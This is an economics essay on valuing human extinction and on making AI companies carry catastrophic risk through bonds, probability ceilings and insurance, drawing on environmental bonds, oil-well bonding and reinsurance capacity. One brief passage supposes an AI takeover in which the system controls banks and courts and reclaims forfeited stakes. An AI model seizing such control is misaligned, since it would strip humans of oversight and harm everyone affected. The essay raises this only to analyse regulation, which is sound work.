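Tseng and colleagues wanted to test discount rates of 1%, 2% and 7%, but any rate above 0.0001% produced negative benefits at some levels of risk. They attributed this to the very long horizon and the way the model handles its end. A longer expected future cannot reduce the present value of output, so the negative results must come from the method. The team tested much smaller rates instead and found that the benefit falls as the rate rises.

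Removing the 1.6-million-year limit and discounting each year's output separately avoids the problem. Assume constant world output of $120 trillion and a yearly extinction risk of 0.8%, the level that the paper derives from the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds for this century. Halving that risk for 100 years is then worth:

| Discount rate | Gain in years of current output | Value |
|---|---|---|
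| 0% | 41 | $5 quadrillion |
| 1% | 12 | $1.4 quadrillion |
| 3% | 3 | $350 trillion |
| 7% | 0.7 | $82 trillion |

Raising the discount rate from 0% to 7% cuts the benefit by a factor of 60. But even at 7%, the world should be willing to give up about eight months of output to halve a risk that large.

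## The view that extinction should not be given a price

The dollar figures so far differ by many orders of magnitude, but they all assume that some sum of money is equivalent to human extinction. Some people reject that assumption. A price is what someone would give up for a thing, or accept in return for losing it, and either way the person is still alive after the trade. If a court awards a widow $10 million for her husband's death, the money does not replace him, but she can pay off the house and send her children to college. After extinction, nobody would be left to spend the money or to sell anything in exchange for it.

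The usual way of valuing lives also assumes consent. The roofer who takes the more dangerous job for an extra $1,420 a year has agreed to the risk and keeps the money, but the eight billion people whom an AI company might endanger have not agreed to anything. Once a regulator names a sum, the company may also see the bond as a fee for permission to risk everyone's lives.

Defenders of pricing reply that they price only small reductions in the probability of extinction, and that people make such trades all the time. Parents who would not sell their child for any sum still drive the child to the cinema, accepting a tiny chance of a fatal crash for an evening's fun. This is a good reply as long as the risks are small, since the value of a statistical life isn't valid for large ones. But the parents fasten the seat belts and stay sober without first working out what the child is worth. A government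 could likewise adopt rules to prevent extinction without first putting a price on it.

### Comparing precautions without a price

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, ranks precautions against global catastrophic risk (GCR) by how much they lower the probability of a catastrophe per dollar. He avoids using the value of a statistical life because it may not suit harms on this scale. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, partly because researchers define "global catastrophe" differently. A full estimate of the damage would also require predicting how the public would react and how much strain a civilization can take before it collapses.

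Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, show how the price drops out. Let X be the badness of the catastrophe, C the cost of a precaution, and d the amount by which it lowers the probability. The benefit per dollar is then

d × X / C.

If two precautions guard against equally bad catastrophes, the same dollar figure applies to both, so their ranking does not depend on whether that figure is $1 quadrillion or $1 quintillion.

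As an illustration, Barrett compares asteroid tracking and deflection, at $7.5 billion over 30 years, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion. Against asteroids and comets alone, tracking and deflection provide about 20 times as much safety per dollar. But stored food would also help people survive a nuclear war, which Barrett assumes is much more likely than an impact. With that benefit included, food storage provides two or three times as much safety per dollar as tracking and deflection.

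The method can also value research in dollars. Suppose the best known precaution costs $10 billion, and researchers find another that removes the same amount of risk for $4 billion. Their study was worth up to $6 billion, however bad the catastrophe would have been.

Baum and Barrett acknowledge that catastrophes differ in severity. To compare food storage with a measure against an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone, a government would need to know roughly how many times worse extinction is than a famine with survivors. People disagree about that ratio for the same reasons they disagree about a dollar figure. Baum and Barrett also note a dispute over whether X still cancels if it is infinite.

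A ranking also doesn't determine when to stop spending. Barrett suggests working down the list until the budget runs out or the risk reaches a target, but someone has to choose that target. A regulator might know that testing AI models buys more safety per dollar than guarding laboratories and still not know whether a company should post a bond of $1 million or $1 billion.

### Weitzman's value of civilization

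The economist Martin Weitzman tried to include the loss of civilization in a cost-benefit calculation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) shows that the expected loss can be unbounded if a risk is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to cap the worst possible loss. He based the cap on a number like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole.

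Weitzman put the value of an ordinary statistical life at very roughly 100 times what a person consumes in a year. He thought the multiple for civilization was presumably much higher and tried 1,000 as an example. If λ is the multiple and q the probability of catastrophe, his assumptions imply that people would give up

qλ / (1 + qλ)

of their consumption to remove the risk.

| Multiple, λ | Share given up to remove a 1-in-200 risk | Share given up to remove a one-in-a-million risk |
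|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

For small risks, the payment rises almost in proportion to the multiple. With world output of $120 trillion, the last column ranges from $12 billion to $1.2 trillion, so the size of the bond depends mostly on the multiple chosen.

Weitzman limited the loss in his analysis with a coefficient "about whose size we are highly unsure". He had no good way to choose its value, but he kept it because the alternatives seemed even more artificial to him. This supports the view that no available evidence can fix a price for civilization. Still, Weitzman did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis, which he thought might reveal something useful.

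### Ceilings on the probability

A regulator can set the highest probability of a catastrophe that it will tolerate, without putting a price on the catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar for reactors, without stating what a life is worth. Under its safety goals, the average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from the plant's accidents no larger than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 200,000 Americans die in accidents each year, roughly six in every 10,000, so the goal allows a yearly risk of about six in 10 million.

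The NRC's commissioners told their staff to make clear that these are "goals" and not limits, so missing one does not automatically make a plant illegal. The agency is still developing numerical targets. Its *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) is a draft guide to approaches its staff would accept.

The reactor goal would be too loose a limit for extinction risk. If an AI system exposed everyone in the world to a risk of six in 10 million a year, it would kill about 4,900 people a year on average, far more than a reactor would by posing the same risk to a few thousand neighbors.

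Setting the ceiling at 0.1% of all other extinction risks would not work well either, because the ceiling would depend on which risks are counted. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* puts the natural risk of extinction at around one in a billion per year, which gives a ceiling of one in a trillion. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, mostly from man-made dangers, is about 0.18% a year, which gives a ceiling of nearly two in a million. The second ceiling is almost two million times as high as the first. It also rises as the world becomes more dangerous, so each reckless project would raise the limit for the next one.

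Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives a ceiling on extinction risk from three obligations to later generations, including fairness and keeping their options open. The acceptable risk is at or below 10⁻²⁰, which Barrett treats as a yearly probability. The risk from natural dangers alone is about 100 billion times greater. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, consider what society should do when estimates are above the acceptable level. But no test of an AI product could distinguish a risk of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁰, so a regulator who took Tonn's ceiling literally would have to ban the product or guess.

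With a less extreme ceiling, a bond can work without a dollar figure for the harm. Suppose a company must spend $50 million on tests to stay below the ceiling, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it if it skips them. By the earlier rule for deterring cheating, a stake above $100 million makes running the tests cheaper than skipping them. The company forfeits the stake for skipping the tests, so the stake can be collected before any catastrophe happens.

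### Avoiding the worst outcome

Regulators may not know the probability well enough to compare it with a ceiling. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what they should do when they know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One candidate is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks better, and you can see that without putting a dollar value on being shot.

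The choice is easy because B gives up so little. The philosopher John Rawls, who defended maximin, thought it made most sense where people care little about the gains they would forgo. AI is a harder case because, as Sunstein warns, eliminating its worst outcomes would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A society that followed maximin for every possible catastrophe might also spend everything on remote dangers and have nothing left for likely ones.

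Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin implies a ban, but most people would probably accept that gamble. If the worst case is catastrophic and waiting for better information would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong precautions are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary.

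Sunstein's test needs no probabilities, but he acknowledges that it requires a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another. Weighing extinction against slower medical progress in this way comes close to putting a price on extinction. The test is more useful for deciding whether to allow an activity than for choosing between a $1 billion stake and a $10 billion one.

### The price implied by a ceiling

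Any ceiling implies a minimum price once someone knows what it costs to meet. Suppose a company's AI system creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year, and the regulator's ceiling is one in 10 million. The company can meet the ceiling by spending $900 million a year, which removes a risk of nine in 10 million. A regulator who knows this and still insists is treating the prevention of extinction as worth at least

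$900 million / 0.0000009 = $1 quadrillion,

or about $122,000 for each person alive. If meeting the ceiling cost $90 billion a year, the minimum would be $100 quadrillion.

The same ceiling can also imply a maximum value for extinction. Suppose another company is exactly at the ceiling and could halve its remaining risk for $1 million a year. The ceiling does not require it to, but forgoing the reduction is worthwhile only if extinction is valued at less than $20 trillion, a fiftieth of the minimum implied for the first company. The regulator could avoid the inconsistency by also requiring cheap improvements below the ceiling, but would then have to decide what counts as cheap.

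Opponents of pricing can fairly reply that the regulator never had these sums in mind, just as a town that spends $3 million searching for a lost child has not decided that the child is worth $3 million. But the town would still want to know if the same money could have saved ten children. Similarly, a regulator who refuses to divide the cost of safety measures by the reduction in risk will not notice that one company is spending $900 million on safety while another leaves a $1 million improvement undone.

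### When no figure means zero

Defenders of pricing also argue that when agencies refuse to put a figure on a harm, they often end up counting it as zero. When EPA stopped valuing the deaths that its air rules prevent, those deaths counted as zero in its totals, even though the agency did not claim that lives are priceless. Under the bonded-recourse design for AI agents, the risk of an engineered pandemic likewise adds nothing to the stake.

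Weitzman objected to analysts' related habit of setting small, imprecise probabilities to exactly zero. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Leigh accepts that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to use, but he thinks that giving up cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to consider how much extinction would destroy.

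*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* suggests that the lack of monetary figures may be one reason societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. It cites an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to making AI more capable. But Posner had published dollar figures for several catastrophes in 2004, so a lack of figures can hardly be the main explanation.

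Refusing to put a price on something can also make its value infinite in practice. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, on which the government had spent more than $100 million, to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The court found that Congress had regarded the value of endangered species as incalculable. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and the builders finished it.

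The court protected the fish because the law prohibited the harm outright, whereas EPA's analysts were adding up costs and benefits, so harm without a price added nothing to the total. A bond law that required companies to cover "all measurable harm" would leave out extinction in the same way. If the law instead set a ceiling and made companies forfeit their stakes for exceeding it, the lack of a price would matter much less.

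## The case for a stake equal to the whole harm

If a regulator settles on a harm figure despite these objections, the simplest rule would make the company post the full amount. An activity that could do $10 million of damage would need a $10 million stake, and one that could cause extinction would need $19 quadrillion, if each life counts at the value based on average world income.

### Why the probability cancels out

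A company bears the full expected cost of a risk when the amount it expects to forfeit equals the harm it expects to cause. If it loses the stake S whenever the harm H occurs, and only then, both losses have the same probability p. The condition is

pS = pH,

and dividing both sides by p gives S = H. The answer is the same whether p is one in ten or one in a billion.

In the earlier example, faulty trading orders had a 1% chance of causing other traders a $10 million loss. A $10 million stake would cost the operator $100,000 on average, the same as the traders' average loss. The operator will therefore buy the $20,000 test, but not one that costs $150,000. The regulator doesn't need to know the probability of the loss or what precautions are available.

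The operator still has to estimate p, the chance of faulty orders. If it believes p is only 0.1%, it will value the test at $10,000 and skip it. The operator probably knows its own system better than a regulator does, but it may be overconfident.

The derivation assumes that the operator always forfeits the stake after causing harm. If investigators trace the harm to the operator only a quarter of the time, the stake has to be four times as large. In general,

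S = H / q,

where q is the chance that the operator forfeits the stake once the harm has occurred.

### The environmental assurance bond

Ecological economists proposed a bond of this kind around 1990. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, considered new activities that might cause unexpected harm, as the sedative thalidomide did when it caused severe birth defects. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of such harm. Perrings proposed that the environmental authority identify the worst outcome it finds believable and include its full cost in the bond, as if it were certain to happen. For effects with a track record, the bond would include only the expected cost, like an insurance premium.

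A hypothetical company wants to release an engineered microbe to digest plastic waste. Shipping the microbe carries a 1% chance of a spill that would cost $100 million to clean up. Scientists also think the microbe could spread and attack water pipes and cable insulation, doing up to $10 billion of damage, but they cannot say how likely that is. In the simplest version of Perrings's formula, the bond is $1 million for the spill plus the full $10 billion.

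Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), proposed returning the bond if the company proves that the damage has not occurred and will not. Costanza and Cornwell, in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (1992), describe the process. The company pays for known damage directly and deposits the cost of the largest potential damage in an interest-bearing escrow account. Whenever it shows that the worst case is smaller than first thought, it gets part of the money back with interest. A quasi-judicial body settles disputes, and the company, not the public, bears the burden of proof. If damage does occur, the money pays for repairs and possibly for compensation.

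Likelihood still matters in this scheme, because the authority has to decide which outcomes are believable. Perrings observes that the Chernobyl meltdown may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it made one much easier to believe in. If an authority had previously dismissed that outcome, its bond for such plants would have risen by the full cost of a meltdown, even though the plants had not changed.

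### How the refund encourages research

Money in escrow may earn less than a company could make by investing it elsewhere. If the difference is 3 percentage points, the microbe company's $10 billion bond costs it $300 million a year. Suppose a $100 million study has an even chance of proving that the microbe cannot survive outside a treatment plant, and that this proof would cut the bond to $2 billion. The smaller bond would save the company $240 million a year, so the expected saving from the study is $120 million in the first year alone. Without a bond, the company would have much less reason to pay for the study, and might prefer not to know the answer.

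In Perrings's model, a firm keeps spending on research until an extra dollar of research saves only a dollar in bond costs. If the bond costs more than the project would earn, the firm either delays the project and continues its research or abandons the project. Perrings expects firms' own studies to understate the dangers, so he would also use the interest on the bond to fund public research.

Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the idea with a computer game. Each player ran a simulated firm for 60 years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for environmental damage after it occurred, in amounts that varied unpredictably. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. Players made more profit per unit of waste under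 the bond, but the bond always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The game also gave players no way to pay for research that would shrink the bond.

### The record of oil and gas bonds

Companies that drill for oil and gas on American federal land post a bond and get it back after they plug their wells and restore the land. The harm is unusually easy to price, because cleaning up a well typically costs between $20,000 and $145,000. Yet the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees the wells, held an average of only $2,122 per well in 2018, according to the congressional auditor GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019). Of the bonds that GAO could match to wells, 84% were too small even if every well was cheap to clean up, and fewer than 1% were large enough for expensive wells.

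A company that must do $20,000 of work to recover $2,122 saves money by walking away. In less than two years, the bureau identified 89 more "orphaned" wells, which had no responsible company left to clean them up and too little bond money to cover the work. Costanza and Cornwell describe the same problem in mining, where some bonds were so low that defaulting cost less than restoring the site.

Most of the well bonds were at legal minimums that dated from the 1950s and 1960s and did not rise with the number of wells. One bond covered 6,654 wells. In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state. It also abolished the $150,000 nationwide bond. Dividing these minimums by the average number of wells that GAO found under each type of bond gives:

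| Type of bond | Average number of wells | Old minimum per well | 2024 minimum per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lease | 10 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Statewide | 49 | $510 | $10,200 |
| Nationwide | 374 | $400 | Abolished |

Even the new minimums do not cover a cheap clean-up. The bureau's own research found that plugging a well costs $35,000 to $200,000, according to *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM’s Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*, a statement from WORC, a network of rural campaign groups.

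In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management proposed going back to its old minimum bonds. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high bonds "tie up significant amounts of capital" and can reduce drilling, and that officials can raise individual bonds when they review them. In 2018, however, only about 14% of bonds were above the minimum, though the bureau has since tightened its reviews.

The bureau's economic analysis, as quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, estimates that lower bonds would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and cost the bureau and the public $1.3 million to $3.0 million. The savings exceed the costs, but the costs leave out 1,440 to 2,400 days of environmental impacts from unplugged wells, which the analysis projects but does not value in dollars.

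Bonds can still help when they are smaller than the harm. The economist James Boyd concluded in a 2001 review that American bonding rules had, on the whole, significantly improved deterrence and the recovery of clean-up costs. Cornwell and Costanza point out that a deposit on a glass bottle may be less than the cost of the worst way to dispose of it, but it makes returning the bottle worthwhile. A small deposit is enough because returning the bottle is easy and everyone knows it is the right precaution.

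### Limits on large bonds

Employers have sometimes considered asking workers to post bonds against shirking. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) draw on research into that idea to identify three obstacles to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the money. An employer who keeps the bond of any worker caught shirking has a reason to make false accusations, and an agency short of funds might likewise exaggerate environmental damage. Letting independent parties hold the bond and judge the claims would reduce this problem.

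A company with a liquidity constraint cannot raise the money even for a worthwhile project. Small oil operators have raised concerns about the higher well bonds, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that full-value bonds on large construction projects have effectively priced out some potential bidders. Some states have responded by accepting bonds for a quarter or a third of a project's cost.

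The law can also limit a bond's size. For example, courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the loss, which could rule out a stake of 4H where investigators trace only a quarter of the harm. In farm pollution, the main example Shogren and colleagues use, it is often hard to tell whose field the chemicals came from.

### A stake against extinction

No one has the cash to post a stake of $19 quadrillion, which is more than 30 times the world's wealth. Hiring a guarantor would not help either. Costanza and Cornwell put a guarantor's usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond, and 1% of $19 quadrillion is $190 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

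Even if a company could post the money, nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. The chance of forfeiture, q in the formula S = H / q, would then be zero, so no stake would be large enough.

An AI takeover that left people alive would cause a similar problem. An AI system that controlled the banks and courts could take back any money it had forfeited. The company behind it might survive, but it could already have lost everything else, so forfeiting the stake would add little to its loss.

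Although the threat of forfeiture fails, the company still pays the cost of tying up the money while everyone is alive. It would therefore still have a reason to do safety research, because it could get the money back by proving that its system could not cause extinction. But that would be much harder to prove than the safety of a well, which an inspector can check after the operator plugs it. Ten safe years would be almost no evidence, because a system with a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing extinction would have a 99.999% chance of getting through them.

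### When nobody can post the stake

Defenders of full bonds accept that some activities would have to stop. Costanza and Cornwell argue that a business unable to carry the financial responsibility should not pass the potential cost on to the public. This is their answer to the complaint that bonds favor large businesses, and they add that small firms could join together to post a bond or, preferably, switch to safer activities. Perrings sees the bond as a way to delay a new activity until researchers know more about it. By this reasoning, if nobody can post a stake against extinction, the government should forbid any activity that might cause it, because the public would otherwise carry a risk that the company and its backers could not.

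A ban also makes the choice of harm figure much less important, because nobody could post a bond of $600 trillion, $19 quadrillion or $5 quintillion. Someone who refuses to put any price on extinction can support the same ban.

The ban is flawed because it applies however unlikely the harm is. This does little damage when companies can afford the stake. A company with a tiny risk can post $10 million, bear the cost of tying it up and expect to get it back, while a company with a large risk will hesitate. But when neither company can post the stake, the rule stops both, despite the difference in risk.

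Suppose a new drug factory has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. If extinction is counted as a $19 quadrillion harm, the expected harm is $19,000, yet the rule would forbid the factory even if its drugs were worth $10 billion to patients. If the chance were 1%, the expected harm would be $190 trillion and a ban would plainly be right.

Perrings's believability test would probably spare the drug factory, because hardly anyone would expect it to end the human race. AI-caused extinction is a harder case, because informed people disagree about whether it is believable. One official might think a new AI system could cause at most a $1 billion accident and ask for a $1 billion stake. Another might find extinction believable and ask for $19 quadrillion, which amounts to a ban. Choosing between them requires judging how likely extinction is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

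## How much loss insurers and reinsurers can absorb

A company that cannot post a large bond might pay an insurer to guarantee it. Insurers that cover American homes, cars and businesses own about $3 trillion in investments, but they already owe much of that money to customers, and they risk only a small part of the rest on any one event.

### Assets, reserves and capital

Suppose an insurer owns $100 million in bonds and shares. It expects to pay $45 million for accidents its customers have already had, so it holds that amount as reserves. Customers have also paid $15 million in advance for cover over the coming months. Subtracting both sums leaves $40 million of capital, which American insurers call surplus. If claims turn out $60 million higher than expected, the insurer cannot pay them all, even though it owns $100 million in assets.

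NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report by the association of American state insurance regulators, puts the industry's claim reserves at $1.03 trillion and its surplus at $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025. The report's bond data imply total cash and investments of about $3.1 trillion, so treating these assets as capital would overstate the industry's capital by a factor of about 2.4. The surplus figure also corrects for assets that are counted twice, because 15% of the investments are shares in affiliated companies, which can include other insurers.

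Falling share prices can shrink insurers' surplus before they pay any claims. Shares in unaffiliated companies make up another 18% of the industry's investments, or about $550 billion. If share prices fell by 40%, insurers would lose about $220 billion, a sixth of their surplus. An AI disaster could easily cause large claims and a stock market crash at the same time, given how much investors have put into AI companies.

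Insurers could not spend their whole surplus on one disaster, because they would have nothing left for the next hurricane. The capital available to back a bond is therefore smaller than their surplus.

### Europe's 1-in-200-year standard

The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of covering its losses over the next 12 months. An insurer with exactly the minimum would lose more than its capital in one year out of 200, on average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such year is about 5%.

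The capital an insurer needs depends heavily on whether claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells each of 10,000 businesses $50 million of cover against AI failures, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $5 billion, and charges that much in premiums. If the failures are independent, even a 1-in-200 year brings only about 126 claims, costing $6.3 billion, so the insurer needs about $1.3 billion of capital.

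But if all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, a single flaw could cause every claim at once. The insurer would then pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 billion in the other. The average cost is still $5 billion a year, but the insurer now needs $495 billion of capital.

If the chance of that shared flaw is one in 1,000 instead, the insurer pays nothing in 99.9% of years. Taken by itself, this business would need no capital under the 1-in-200 standard, although it could cost the insurer $500 billion. A bond against catastrophe mostly covers risks at least this unlikely, so an insurer could guarantee one, meet the standard and still be unable to pay.

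### Adding up the industry's capital

Insurers pass on some of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Aon, a large broker, counts a record $800 billion of reinsurance capital at mid-2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Gallagher Re (2026), another large broker, counts $688 billion.

| Source of capital | Aon | Gallagher Re |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsurers themselves | $655.5 billion | $541 billion |
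| Outside investors | $144.5 billion | $147 billion |
| Total | $800 billion | $688 billion |

The brokers nearly agree on how much capital outside investors supply, so the gap comes from their estimates of reinsurers' own capital. Gallagher Re counts only capital "dedicated" to reinsurance. Many large reinsurers also sell ordinary insurance, and the two brokers probably differ over how much of those companies' capital to include.

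Much of the outside money is in catastrophe bonds. Investors put up cash at the start, earn interest on it, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The market for these bonds and similar securities reached $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn* (2026). As with a stake, someone provides the money beforehand, but investors in a catastrophe bond can't influence whether a hurricane strikes.

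American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of $1.30 trillion at mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). Adding this to the reinsurance total would count some capital twice, because the American figure includes reinsurers based in the United States.

Estimating how much capital insurers hold worldwide requires some guesswork. Contant (2020), in *How much premium it would take for P&C insurers to absorb global*, reports an estimate that property and casualty insurers worldwide collect $1.6 trillion in premiums a year. American insurers wrote $659 billion of premiums in 2020, about 41% of that. If that share has not changed, and insurers elsewhere hold as much capital per dollar of premiums as American ones do, the world's insurers hold about $3.2 trillion in capital. If insurers elsewhere hold only half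 as much per dollar of premiums, the total is about $2.2 trillion.

Even the higher figure is only a fifth of Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion estimate of Covid's cost to the United States, and about one six-thousandth of the $19 quadrillion that results from valuing everyone alive at world-average income.

### How much is available for one event

S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* (2026) examines 20 leading reinsurers. Together they have budgeted about $21 billion for the natural catastrophe losses they expect in 2026. If losses stay within that budget, S&P expects the group to earn about $51 billion before tax. The reinsurers could therefore absorb roughly $73 billion in catastrophe losses, the budget plus the profit, before using up any capital.

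S&P also judges that the group would remain very well capitalized after insured losses of more than $300 billion across the whole industry. It assumes that the 20 reinsurers bear about 20% of the industry's catastrophe losses, so their share of a $300 billion loss would be $60 billion. In 2025 they bore only about 14%. Reinsurers usually start paying only after an insurer's own losses pass a high threshold, so ordinary insurers would have to pay most of the rest.

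Reinsurers also limit how much of their capital they expose to catastrophes. In a year of natural disasters so severe that it is expected only once in 250 years, the group would lose about 21% of its capital. The rest has to back everything else the reinsurers have promised to cover, such as lawsuits over injuries and defective products.

Losses much smaller than that would leave shareholders with too low a return. According to Artemis, Gallagher Re calculates that reinsurers could absorb an extra event costing insurers $50 billion to $75 billion in 2026 and still earn their cost of equity, the return that shareholders expect for the risk they take.

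These amounts are similar to the largest losses insurers have faced. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was probably the most expensive single event, at roughly $100 billion in today's prices. The California wildfires of 2025 cost insurers about $40 billion.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers and reinsurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. That was about a tenth of the surplus that American property and casualty insurers then held, and foreign reinsurers paid much of it. Yet the loss led insurers and reinsurers to pull back from terrorism cover. After a first serious AI accident, insurers might likewise refuse to renew the guarantees that a regulator relied on for AI companies, even if they still had plenty of capital.

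### The argument over pandemic losses in 2020

When governments closed businesses in early 2020, many owners hoped their business interruption insurance would replace the lost income. Insurers replied that these policies normally cover only closures caused by physical damage, such as damage from a fire. Lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, D.C. considered making insurers pay anyway.

APCIA's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis*, an April 2020 statement by the insurers' trade group, put closure losses for businesses with fewer than 100 employees at $255 billion to $431 billion a month and warned that this was far more than the industry could pay. Insurers were collecting about $4.5 billion a month in premiums for the relevant commercial property policies, and the whole industry had a surplus of roughly $800 billion.

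A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management found that the trade group had assumed the worst case. Only about 40% of small firms had business interruption cover, and most of those policies explicitly excluded pandemics. Lawrence Powell, an insurance professor at the University of Alabama, estimated that insurers might owe at most $120 billion a month. Dividing the $800 billion surplus by each estimate shows how long it would have lasted:

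| Estimate | Monthly loss | Time to exhaust the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| APCIA, firms with fewer than 500 employees | $393 billion to $668 billion | 1.2 to 2 months |
| APCIA, firms with fewer than 100 employees | $255 billion to $431 billion | 1.9 to 3.1 months |
| Powell's maximum for small firms | $120 billion | 6.7 months |

The trade group had an obvious interest in high estimates, and its lobbying succeeded. New Jersey's bill stalled, and Washington's city council shelved its plan. But even the losses Powell estimated would have used up the surplus in about seven months, and insurers still had to pay claims for fires and car crashes. The group was probably right that private insurers could not have replaced the income lost in a long shutdown.

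But insurers had never promised to pay for these pandemic losses. Tyler Leverty, an insurance professor at the University of Wisconsin, said that counting only policies without a pandemic exclusion would reduce the bill to "millions per month". The industry avoided ruin mainly because it had already refused to cover pandemics, and many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI.

### What insurers offer AI companies

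OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, the largest amount cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Specialist policies for businesses that use AI typically pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, whereas a large company can buy billions of dollars of property insurance.

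Some AI companies already face claims above these limits. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. The company warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The small amounts of coverage on offer support this warning, although companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

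Ordinary business policies may soon cover less AI-related harm. An organization that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability insurance took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. A filing by the insurer W.R. Berkley would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

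A filing does not always lead to an exclusion. AIG obtained permission but told regulators that it had no current plans to use it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In September, however, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

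Insurers may have to pay AI claims under policies that do not mention AI, even though they never charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies. This "silent" cover is a poor basis for a bond because nobody knows how much of it a court would enforce, and insurers can remove it when a policy renews, usually after a year.

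### Why the limits are low, and whether they could rise

The example of 10,000 businesses using one AI model is close to the actual market. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

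Insurers also have little idea what a typical AI claim costs. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Customers know much more than insurers about which AI systems they use and how well they supervise them. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, the most careless businesses have the strongest reason to buy.

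Trout and colleagues nevertheless think insurers could offer individual businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Several insurers would share each large policy, with one paying the first part of a loss and others paying successive parts above it. To make this possible, the industry would have to pool its records of AI accidents, agree on safety standards, and model how one failure could hit many customers. Insurers would also have to test AI agents directly, because the technology changes too quickly for past claims to predict future losses reliably.

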